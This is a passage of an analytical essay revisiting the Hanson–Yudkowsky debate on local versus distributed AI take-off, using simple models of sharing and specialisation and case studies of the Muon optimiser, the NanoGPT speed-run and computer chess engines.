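By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that open-source chess programs had undeniably led to faster progress, because their developers shared more of their algorithms. This and Hanson's argument that AI designs would converge had moved him significantly towards thinking that a distributed take-off was "not completely unthinkable".

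He still expected a local one, mainly because he thought the returns on improving intelligence would be large enough to outweigh most other uncertainties. The incompatibility of AI systems, his main argument in the 2008 post, was now a lesser reason. Evidence that improvements carry over between systems therefore weakens the 2008 argument much more than the 2013 one.

The claim that a small team could pull ahead has fared worse. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even of 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's, and in 2011 that about ten insights separated existing AI from such a mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats the role of computing power as strong evidence against his view. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, succeeded chiefly because graphics chips let its makers train a much larger network, and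 the computing power behind leading systems then doubled about every six months until 2020. Even if a small team keeps its algorithm secret, it cannot get a hundred thousand chips through ingenuity alone.

Some people still defend the small-team scenario. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, calls it "brain in a box in a basement" and expects something close to it. He thinks a learning method like the human brain's, which nobody has yet discovered, would need far less computing power than language models do. If such a method exists, the history of language models is weak evidence of how fast its discoverer could progress.

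### Public work, private work and a larger budget

Yudkowsky also suggested in 2013 that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it. Even if open-source projects would otherwise lead to a distributed take-off, a project with enough money, computing power and skilled researchers might pull ahead. The modern case for closed development is similar but more modest. On this view, a closed laboratory can pull ahead without a secret trick or a take-off, by using others' published work while keeping its own secret and by spending more than any rival.

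In 2008, Yudkowsky assumed that improvements to one AI system would not spread because they would not fit others. If that were so, a closed laboratory could make little use of public work and would have little reason to hide its own. The modern argument requires the opposite: the laboratory must be able to use other people's improvements, and they must be able to use its improvements if they learn about them.

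The earlier example of a hundred projects shows how large the resulting lead might be. Suppose 99 of them each find and publish 14 one-per-cent improvements a year, while the hundredth, a closed project with ten times the budget, finds 140 and hides them. After a year the closed project has 1,526 improvements and each rival has 1,386, so it is about four times as good as they are. But the others together find 140 improvements in 37 days, so it is only a little over five weeks ahead.

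Ten times the budget probably does not buy ten times the improvements. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, the closed laboratory finds about 44 improvements instead of 140, and is 55 per cent better than its rivals instead of four times as good. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for research, so a company with ten times a rival's computing power may have much less than ten times as much for experiments.

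The project's secrets would also have to last. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. If each of the 140 improvements leaks after three months, only about 35 are private at any time. The laboratory is then about 40 per cent better than the rest, with a lead of nine days. That lead doesn't grow from year to year, because old secrets leak as fast as the laboratory finds new ones. Private work also adds less where the training data is public. According to Interconnects, open models are likely to stay close behind in programming, because anyone can train on public code and a computer can check many of the answers automatically.

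Finally, the closed laboratory's lead and its progress both depend on how much the others publish. Gan points out that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, but that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private. Suppose the other 99 laboratories publish only a tenth of what they find, and no secrets leak. Each of them then gains about 151 improvements a year instead of 1,386. The closed laboratory's lead grows from five weeks to about ten months, but its own progress falls from 1,526 improvements a year to 279.

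## When specialisation makes up for lost outside contributions

Hanson and Yudkowsky may each be right about a different kind of field. Whether a project improves faster alone or in a group depends on how much work the others do, how much of that work the project can use, and how much it gains by specialising. A simple model combines these quantities, using numbers that are illustrations rather than estimates.

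In a simple model, N equal projects each produce one unit of improvement a year, and each can use a fraction *t* (the transferability) of what the others produce. A project that shares, and follows the common standards that make sharing easier, gains 1 + t(N − 1) units a year. A fully isolated project has only its own work, but it can ignore common standards and design all the parts of its system to fit one another. If this makes it *s* times as productive (its specialisation gain), it gains *s* units a year. Isolation is faster only if *s* is greater than 1 + t(N − 1).

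With 50 projects and a transferability of 0.1, a sharing project gains 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9 units, so a loner would have to be almost six times as productive as a conventional project to keep up. If only a hundredth of outside work is usable, the loner needs a specialisation gain of just over 1.49.

Larger projects also need a smaller specialisation gain to justify isolation. If a project does 40 per cent of all the work in its field, its rivals together do 1.5 times as much as it does. If it could use half of their work, sharing would give it the equivalent of 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 times its own output, so isolation would be justified if specialisation multiplied its output by more than 1.75. One of 50 equal projects, also able to use half of the others' work, would need a multiplier above 25.5.

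| Transferability | Gain needed by one of 50 equal projects | Gain needed by one of 10 equal projects | Gain needed by a project doing 40% of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 5.5 | 1.75 |

The model adds improvements together instead of compounding them. When several projects find the same improvement, outside work is worth less than the table implies.

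A project that practises one-way secrecy gains s + t(N − 1), but its transferability will probably fall as its system diverges from the standard, because less outside work will fit. If its specialisation gain is 1.5 and its transferability falls from 0.1 to 0.04, then among 50 projects it gains 1.5 + 0.04 × 49 = 3.46 units a year. This is more than twice what it would gain in full isolation but well below the 5.9 it would gain by following the standard. Among ten projects it gains 1.86 units, almost as much as the 1.9 it would gain by following the standard. A specialised design is much safer in a field with few other contributors.

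### The temptation to free-ride

A project can also keep its work secret without diverging from the common design. If one of the 50 projects does this, it still gains 5.9 units a year, while each of the others now gains 5.8. It saves the effort of publishing and moves slightly ahead, but if all 50 stop publishing, each gains only one unit a year.

Contributing benefits a project if it makes other people's later work more useful to that project. For example, when other projects adopt a laboratory's method, what they build on it is more likely to fit that laboratory's system. Suppose that preparing work for release takes 5 per cent of a project's effort. The project makes up for that effort if its transferability rises from 0.1 to 0.101, because the increase applies to the work of 49 others. To make up for the lead it gives away too, it needs a rise to about 0.103. With four rivals instead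 of 49, the required increases are about twelve times as large, so a handful of leading laboratories have less to gain from publishing than the members of a large community.

The design of the shared work also affects the temptation to free-ride. Baldwin and Clark (2006) modelled open-source software in *The Architecture of Participation* and found that developers have more reason to join a project, and free-ride less, when its code is split into separate modules. Each developer can then improve one part and get the others' useful work in exchange.

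Some survey evidence suggests that contributors get a return. Boysel and Lawson, in *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, report on a Linux Foundation survey from late 2025 with 567 usable responses. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*, respondents put the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times the costs on average, and the benefits of using open-source software at 4.8 times the costs. These are organisations' estimates of their own returns, and the Linux Foundation exists to support open-source projects. Organisations that don't contribute still get most of the benefit of using the software, so only the return on contributing bears on whether to contribute.

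### What a private version costs to maintain

An organisation that changes open-source software and keeps the changes to itself has a private fork. Whenever the public version changes, the organisation's engineers have to reconcile the two. If the organisation gets its changes accepted into the public version instead, it shares that work with everyone else who maintains the software.

In the same survey, 45 per cent of organisations said they kept private forks. The most common reason, which 54 per cent gave, was a need for custom features. The average organisation had 86 forks and spent about 60 hours on each in every release cycle. The Linux Foundation puts the total at 5,160 hours, or $258,000. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees spent 147 hours, and those with more than 5,000 spent 11,152.

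Google's version of Linux shows how the work of maintaining a separate version can grow. In 2021 most machines in its data centres ran an older public version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 9,000 of Google's own changes. Some added features that the public version lacked, such as rules for which program to stop when a machine runs out of memory. Every two years or so, engineers moved all the changes to a newer kernel, according to a talk by two of them reported in *Moving Google toward the mainline* (Edge, 2021).

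Between these moves, Google missed other people's bug fixes unless someone found them and copied them over by hand. Its own fixes were of little use to anyone else because they applied to a kernel that was years old. Each move also took longer than the last because there were more changes to carry over. The engineers thought this was unsustainable, and Google started a second kernel, Icebreaker, that would stay close to the public one. By the time of the talk, the engineers had dropped about 30 of the 9,000 changes because public Linux now included them.

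In the model's terms, Google's transferability fell between moves, and each move used up some of its specialisation gain. Google still kept its private kernel for years, presumably because the custom features were worth the effort. That can be sensible. Suppose a project has a specialisation gain of 1.5 and keeps its transferability at the standard level by spending part of its effort adapting outside work. It can spend up to a third of its effort this way before dropping its special design would be better, since two-thirds of 1.5 is one.

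### Integrated and modular design

Specialisation helps most when designers cannot cleanly separate the parts of a system. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* calls two parts interdependent if the design of one depends on the design of the other, and modular if anyone can make either part from a specification. To write that specification, designers must know which properties of a part matter, and be able to measure them and predict how the parts will interact. If they can't do all this, one team has to develop both parts together.

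Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used this distinction to explain why industries shift from integrated to modular products. In a 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he argued that common standards limit engineers so much that their products fall short of what is technically possible. While customers still want better performance, a company that designs the whole system therefore has a large advantage. In the early years of computing, for example, IBM had 70 per cent of the market and 95 per cent of the profits. Once products are better than most customers need, customers care more about getting exactly what they want quickly, and modular products outcompete integrated ones.

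Christensen's account agrees with Hanson's about how a technology ends up, but it gives an isolated developer an advantage at the start. It implies that AI laboratories have reason to integrate as long as their customers want more capability than any model offers. However, Christensen was explaining which companies win customers and profits, and a company can win both without improving its technology faster.

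His forecasts about Apple were also wrong. He predicted in 2006 that modular competitors would overtake the iPod, and doubted the iPhone's prospects in 2007 and 2012. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* argues that he had studied business buyers, who compare specifications and prices. Consumers also value ease of use, and no product can have too much of that. If customers never find a product "good enough", an integrated design can keep its advantage.

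Baldwin and Clark emphasised that modular design adds choice. For example, three teams might each design a two-part system, with parts that score 5 and 9, 8 and 4, and 6 and 6 respectively. If buyers must take a whole system from one team, the best they can get is 14. If the parts are interchangeable, they can combine the second team's first part with the first team's second part and get 17. An integrated design is better only if fitting the two parts to each other adds more than three points. With more teams, the best available parts tend to improve, so integration has to add more.

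Creating the standard also has a cost. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) add up the value of being able to experiment with each module separately and subtract the cost of creating the modular architecture. The investment is justified if the result is positive.

Their main historical case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers with compatible processors and standard connections that let other companies attach their own devices without IBM's permission. More than 200 firms had entered the industry by 1980, as Baldwin recalled in a later article, and 80 per cent of them made modules instead of whole systems. That year, the independent firms' combined market value passed IBM's. IBM had gained a great deal from the modular design but could not keep the gains to itself. Pil and Cohen, in *Modularity*, describe the same trade-off for a single company. Modular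 products are easier to imitate, but they help their maker find its next innovation faster.

The type of work also matters. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) contrasts production in steps with platforms. If three steps in a factory can handle 100, 80 and 30 units an hour, the factory makes 30, and speeding up the first step doesn't increase output. A manager who controls the whole process can find the slowest step and fix it. On a platform, many firms can try out different components, and users can pick the best. AI development has elements of both. Chips, network and data supply all limit the speed of a training run, which favours a single organisation, but many independent developers can build tools around a finished model.

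### Chips designed for neural networks

The gains from specialisation have been measured most clearly in hardware. In 2013 Google estimated that it would need to double its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day, so it designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that could run only neural networks. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018), experts put the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and Google reported a performance gain equal to seven years of ordinary progress in chips.

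Such a gain happens once, while the shared alternative keeps improving. A specialised chip that starts out twice as fast as a general-purpose one loses its lead in 21 months if general-purpose chips improve by 48 per cent a year, as they did in 2000–2004. At 8 per cent a year, the rate in 2008–2013, the lead lasts nine years. The break-even model treats *s* as a permanent increase in the rate of progress, so a gain that lasts only until the next shared advance is worth much less than the model implies.

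Thompson and Spanuth calculated when a specialised chip is worth buying. They assumed that the price of one specialised chip would buy a series of improving general-purpose chips over T years. The specialised chip is the better purchase if its initial speed advantage is greater than (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT), where r is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement of general-purpose chips. This expression is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the T years, relative to their starting speed. T is shorter when the maker can spread its design costs over more chips.

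| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed when general-purpose chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | about 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | about 83,000 | 15,000 |

These figures assume design costs of $30 million and leave out the cost of rewriting software. At $11 a line, rewriting a 100,000-line program would add about $1 million. That cost discourages switching in either direction, so a project that has specialised may stay with its choice after the advantage has gone.

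The same logic applies to AI designs that depart from common standards. A large project can spread the cost of its own system over more work. It has more to gain from specialising when shared methods are improving slowly, because fast-improving ones may overtake its special design by the time it is finished.

However, a specialised chip need not cut a project off from outside work. The TPU ran neural networks in general, so Google could still use other people's network designs. Deep learning grew rapidly on graphics chips that anyone could buy, and by 2016 Nvidia reported that these chips could train on 35 times as many images per second as general-purpose processors. Sharing methods is more likely to become difficult when a laboratory designs a model around features that only its own chips have, because methods developed elsewhere may run badly on its hardware and its own methods may run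 badly elsewhere.

### Dividing effort between hardware and software

Even a laboratory that keeps all its methods secret usually has to buy hardware. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman worked out how an AI project should divide its effort between improving its own software and earning money for hardware. He assumed that the project could buy hardware but not algorithms.

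Let S be the quality of the project's software, H the amount of its hardware and A the share of its effort that goes into software. The AI's capability, I, rises with S^α × H^β, where the weights α and β represent how much each input matters. The AI does the work itself, so a more capable AI makes faster progress on both:

dS/dt = bAI

dH/dt = c(1 − A)I

A unit of effort improves the software by *b* or adds *c* units of hardware. The project should shift effort towards whichever activity raises its capability more, until an extra unit of effort raises it equally in either. That happens when αb/S = βc/H, or H/S = βc/(αb). To keep this balance, the project must add hardware and software in the same ratio, so c(1 − A)/(bA) must also equal βc/(αb). *b* and *c* cancel, which leaves A = α/(α + β).

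With equal weights, A is one half, because only the product of software and hardware then matters, and a given amount of effort yields a product proportional to A(1 − A). An even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while an 80–20 split gives only 0.16. If hardware becomes three times cheaper, the product triples at every split, so the even split is still best.

Hoffman extended this result to hardware that gets steadily cheaper, where it holds only approximately. The best ratio of hardware to software then keeps rising, so the project has to put more than half its effort into hardware. If hardware prices fall a third as fast as software improves, software's share of that effort is about 43 per cent.

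Money from investors shifts the split in the other direction because it can buy hardware but, on Hoffman's assumption, not algorithms. With equal weights, a project should put all of its own effort into private software once investors supply more than half of its total resources. Laboratories that raise billions of dollars for chips are close to this point, so they have more reason to concentrate on the algorithms they cannot buy.

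A project that can buy algorithms should do so whenever earning the money takes less effort than doing the research. If that is true of all software, the project should spend all its effort earning money and divide the proceeds between software and hardware. Its progress then depends on what the rest of the economy has for sale. Hoffman concluded that a single winner would be unlikely in such a world, because others could assemble an equally advanced AI whenever doing so was profitable.

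When a method is published for free, a developer pays only to make it work in its own system. But a cheap algorithm is worth adopting only if enough of its benefit carries over. If buying an algorithm costs a fifth as much as developing one but provides only a tenth of the benefit, the buyer should do the research itself.

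## Whether improvements carry over from one AI system to another

How much of an outside improvement a project can use depends on the kind of improvement. Written methods, software libraries and trained weights, for example, differ greatly in how well they fit other systems. In 2008, Hanson expected AI systems to become similar enough for most improvements to carry over, while Yudkowsky expected most not to. AI has changed enough since then to check both predictions.

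### Methods, software and data

Methods carry over best when projects build similar systems, and most leading projects now do. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and according to Nvidia the most advanced now use the same variety, the mixture of experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. When one laboratory finds a better way to train one of these models, its competitors could usually try it too.

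Trying an improvement from another system takes skill, though. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave AI agents 19 tasks, each of which was to reproduce a known improvement to a small model's training program. The agents received the earlier program and, in some versions, hints that ranged from an outline of the code to a description like one in a research paper. Agents from 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Today's agents are much better at programming, so turning a paper into working code is probably easier now.

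Some methods work on one family of models and fail on another. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics-focused model from Alibaba's Qwen family by reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a model for good answers. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, apparently because the training brought out habits the model already had. Random rewards often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. A researcher who tested a new method only on Qwen could easily mistake a peculiarity of Qwen for a general improvement.

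Software libraries save their users the work of rebuilding a method. The NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives unusually clean measurements of how much they help. In October 2024 the record fell from 13.1 minutes to 12.0 when the organiser installed a new version of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) reports that a month later a contestant cut the time by 30 per cent, from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, by adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another.

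These savings depend on similar hardware. FlashAttention 3, another library that the contestants adopted, was written for one generation of Nvidia chips. A lab with different chips can use the idea but has to write its own code.

Text is the easiest thing to reuse because it does not depend on the model's design, and each developer can split it into tokens in its own way. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used similar amounts of computing power but were not limited to such text. Anyone can now train a different model on the same collection. The best mix of code, web pages and books carries over less well, because it may change with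 the model's size and purpose.

### Reusing and merging trained weights

A developer who fine-tunes an existing model keeps nearly everything it has learned, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new one. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics. Most of that ability must already have been in Qwen, because 1,000 questions are far too few to teach mathematics from scratch.

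Improvements made by fine-tuning are harder to carry over. When the original developer releases a better model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one normally has to repeat the work. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adding the difference to the next version of the base model. With eight-billion-parameter models, transferring the difference from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 raised the newer model's score on a set of hard science questions by about ten percentage points without further training. The two versions were closely related, and the technique works less well as models become less similar.

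Merging combines two trained models into one, most simply by averaging their weights. It usually fails for models that developers trained separately from the start. For example, the first neuron in one network might respond to apples and the second to pears, while in the other network the order is reversed. Each network can tell the two fruits apart, but after averaging, each neuron responds half to apples and half to pears, so the merged network can't. A layer with a thousand neurons can hold the same knowledge in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 different orders, and separately trained networks differ in other ways too. If both models are fine-tuned copies of one original, their neurons mostly still correspond, and the merged model can be better than either.

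Developers can combine improvements to a model without sharing the data behind them. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), researchers at AI2 and their colleagues gave several data owners the same public model. Each owner trained an extra module on its own data, and the researchers joined the modules into one mixture-of-experts model. The combined model scored 41 per cent better, on average, than the public model. Every owner had to start from the same model, so the method would not let OpenAI and Google combine their present models.

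Of these kinds of improvement, weights therefore pass on the most to someone who builds directly on them, but are the least useful to someone with a different system. A method passes on much less, but far more projects can use it.

### How Muon spread from a contest to the largest models

Muon is an example of a shared improvement that spread. It is an optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of examples. It first appeared in the NanoGPT speed-run, which the researcher Keller Jordan set up in 2024. Contestants race to train a model to predict web text with a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They started from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, which trained a model with 124 million parameters in 45 minutes.

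The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole grid of weights as a unit. Any change to the grid combines separate directions, a few of which are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon gives all the directions roughly equal strength, so the weak ones also contribute to learning.

Calculating the directions exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut. Each step replaces a direction's strength *s* with 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵, and Muon runs five steps. Two directions that start with strengths of 1 and 0.1 end at about 0.70 and 0.71. Muon can apply the formula to the whole grid at once with ordinary matrix multiplication, so it never has to identify the directions.

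Muon was built partly from other people's work. Jordan and several collaborators had developed many of its details in an earlier contest, which used small pictures instead of text. Two other researchers, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, suggested the shortcut in a draft paper that Bernstein sent to Jordan. On 4 October 2024 Muon cut the speed-run record by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Jordan estimated that Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from each example and added less than 2 per cent to the running time. A contestant helped improve it within a week, and later that month Jordan spread its extra calculations over the eight chips.

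Saving a few minutes on eight chips matters little in itself, but Muon became valuable when laboratories with far more hardware used it. In February 2025 Moonshot AI reported that Muon also worked for training a 16-billion-parameter model that uses about three billion parameters at a time. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates for different parts of the network to make this work. Moonshot trained the model on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot found Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW.

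In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon. At that size Muon needed another change, to stop some of the numbers inside the model from growing until training became unstable. In nine months Muon had moved from the contest to a model about 8,000 times as large. The Chinese company Z.ai later used it for GLM-5, and Nvidia built it into the software it offers for training large models. In Nvidia's test on Kimi K2, the extra work Muon requires slowed the rest of training by about 2 per cent.

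The size of the saving is less certain than the fact that Muon spread.

| Source | What it compared | Advantage over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, October 2024 | The contest model, 124 million parameters | About 1.5 times as much learned per example |
| Moonshot, February 2025 | Models trained with the best balance of size and data | About half the computing power |
| Essential AI, May 2025 | Five sizes, 100 million to 4 billion parameters | 10–15 per cent fewer tokens |

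The last row comes from *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). The measures differ, and some researchers tuned AdamW more carefully than others for the comparison. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tuned every optimiser they tested. They found that optimisers of Muon's type were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If that decline continued, the largest models would gain little.

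Later evidence is more favourable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. Its advantage grew when the models trained on larger batches of examples, which matters to laboratories that want to spread one training run over many chips. However, AdamW worked better for one kind of weight in the 30-billion-parameter model's Mamba layers, an alternative to the Transformer's usual way of relating tokens.

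Muon does not suit every part of a network. *Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tells users to keep AdamW for the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back. Muon also seems to lose its advantage when a developer fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with AdamW, since Moonshot found the two optimisers about equal there. A developer who starts from another project's weights may therefore not get the full benefit of a third project's method.

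Large clusters add another difficulty, because the version of Muon that existed in early 2025 could not stop chips from repeating one another's calculations. *Dion* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that Muon would add only 0.5 per cent to the work of training a model with 405 billion parameters, but that figure is theoretical and assumes no such repetition. Nvidia's engineers later reorganised how the chips divide the work. Muon could still be used elsewhere, but each new setting required some engineering, and most of the engineers published what they did.

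### The contest's record times

The speed-run has kept getting faster, partly through improvements to Muon. *NorMuon* (2025) describes a modified version that its developers tested on the contest's own program. The original Muon needed 6 per cent more training steps than NorMuon to reach the same accuracy on the small model, and 15 per cent more on one with 350 million parameters. When a contestant added NorMuon to the record program, the time fell by only 0.6 per cent, and further tuning saved another 1.4 per cent. An improvement can lose much of its value in a system that already has other improvements.

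| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better settings and a newer way to represent word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | Smaller batches |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | Many small changes |
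| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Less precise arithmetic, a large table of short phrases and other changes |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a store of text |

Many contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun brought in ideas from elsewhere. A classification of the 77 records up to March 2026 attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to methods contestants imported directly, a threefold speed-up to methods they adapted and a 1.6-fold speed-up to methods they invented. These multiply to give the contest's total speed-up of roughly 31-fold. Contestants limited to ideas from within the contest would have made far less progress. The imported share was larger at first, when the program was behind current research. After January 2025, a third of the records rested on new ideas, few of which were published in a journal. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the improvements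 of autumn 2025 had appeared only in the contest's public code.

AI agents have also relied on the shared record. The AI company Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of the contest that focuses on optimisers. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record without human help. In a related experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning and combining methods but struggled to produce new ideas, and needed new human records to keep improving.

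The latest record made use of the computer's ordinary processors, which in earlier records had been mostly idle while the eight chips trained the model. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, which lists the tokens that tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a sixfold speed-up, compared with a speed-up of about 5.4 times from all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

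It is unclear how much of this would help a large model. The small model sees too little text to learn most phrases by itself, while a large one can learn them from trillions of tokens. Early in the contest, Jordan acknowledged that some of its tricks would probably not work at larger sizes. But he also found that the October 2024 program, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program.

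### Computer chess

Computer chess offers a longer record, with shared and secret projects competing for the same prize for two decades. Programmers can measure progress precisely by playing programs against each other and calculating Elo ratings. A program rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

In June 2005 the French programmer Fabien Letouzey released the source code of Fruit 2.1, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Six months later Vasik Rajlich released Rybka, whose code was secret, and it soon led the rating lists. Rajlich said in an interview that he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards" and taken many things from it. He also said several other programs had jumped in strength after Fruit's release. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association decided that Rajlich had copied from Fruit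 and another program, Crafty, and took away the world titles Rybka had won from 2007 to 2010. Rajlich denied copying code, and programmers still argue about how much of the resemblance came from code rather than ideas.

Rybka's secrets did not last either. In 2009 anonymous programmers published a strong program called Ippolit, which Rajlich said they had reverse-engineered from Rybka. The next leader, Houdini, was also closed-source, but its author credited ideas from the Ippolit family of programs and from the open-source program Stockfish. For most of the decade after Fruit, the strongest program was usually a closed one that used ideas from public ones. This one-way secrecy worked well for individual programmers while others kept publishing.

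Stockfish began in 2008, when Marco Costalba made his own version of an open-source program by Tord Romstad. Its progress accelerated in 2013 after Gary Linscott built Fishtest, which runs tests on volunteers' computers. A programmer proposes a change, and the volunteers' machines play the new version against the old one until the result is statistically clear. Changes that pass then go through a second test with longer games. Most of the useful changes add only a point or two to the rating. A two-point gain raises the expected score from 50 per cent to about 50.3 per cent, so distinguishing it from luck takes tens of thousands of games, more than most programmers could run alone.

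Stockfish gained about 120 Elo points in the first year of Fishtest and reached the top of the major rating lists. In 2014 it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading contest between programs, by 35.5 to 28.5 against Komodo, a commercial program whose code was secret. But Komodo, whose developers could read everything that Stockfish's developers had done, won the next two finals between them, by 33.5 to 30.5 and 53.5 to 46.5. Stockfish regained the title in 2016.

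In December 2017 a closed laboratory, DeepMind, overtook both with AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games. It learned by playing 44 million games against itself, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and surpassed Stockfish after about four hours. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only about 80,000, but AlphaZero's neural network evaluated them much better.

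Romstad objected that the first match had used an old version of Stockfish, with too little memory and an unsuitable time limit. DeepMind addressed many of these complaints in a 1,000-game match, published in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half its lead in the first match.

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not the program or its weights. In early 2018 Linscott and others started Leela Chess Zero, an open project that rebuilt AlphaZero from the description, using volunteers' graphics chips instead of Google's chips. When it first competed at TCEC that April, it won one of 28 games in the lowest division, and only because its opponent crashed, but it won the final thirteen months later.

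| Date | Match | Score | Approximate rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | AlphaZero–Stockfish 8 | 64–36 | 100 |
| 2018 | AlphaZero–Stockfish 8 | 574.5–425.5 | 52 |
| February 2019 | Stockfish–Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| May 2019 | Leela–Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| April 2020 | Leela–Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish–Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| October 2020 | Stockfish–Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |

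The organisers of TCEC choose the opening moves, so its scores are only roughly comparable with DeepMind's.

Stockfish's next big improvement came from another game. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a small neural network for shogi, or Japanese chess. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its earlier calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast on an ordinary processor. Hisayori Noda adapted it to chess. Stockfish's developers added it in August 2020, and their tests showed a gain of about 90 points. Adapting the network to chess was much easier because shogi programmers had already borrowed Stockfish's method of searching through moves.

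From 2021 the developers also trained Stockfish's network on data from Leela. They used Leela's data rather than its weights because its network was far larger and had a different design, whereas any network could be trained on positions and their evaluations. In 2023 they removed the last hand-written rules for judging positions. The strongest program now combined an open-source search, a network design from shogi and a rival's data. It had also adopted the main lesson of AlphaZero, that a network can learn to judge positions better than rules written by programmers can.

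Fishtest and NNUE fit Hanson's picture of a community that accumulates small improvements and takes in large ones from outside. AlphaZero fits Yudkowsky's, since one well-funded project won after discarding decades of accumulated chess knowledge. But AlphaZero was not fully isolated. It used published research on neural networks and on searching through moves, and Leela's developers could follow only because DeepMind published its method.

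The open programs were also catching up with a system that DeepMind had stopped improving. DeepMind had no reason to keep spending on chess once it had shown what AlphaZero could do, whereas a company that earns billions from its best AI model has reason to keep improving it. Work on chess programs is easier to share, because anyone with a home computer can test a change by playing games, while few people can test an idea for training the largest language models. Playing better chess also doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs. If an AI system could improve its own successor, a lead like AlphaZero's might grow before anyone could rebuild the system.

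### How the 2008 predictions have fared

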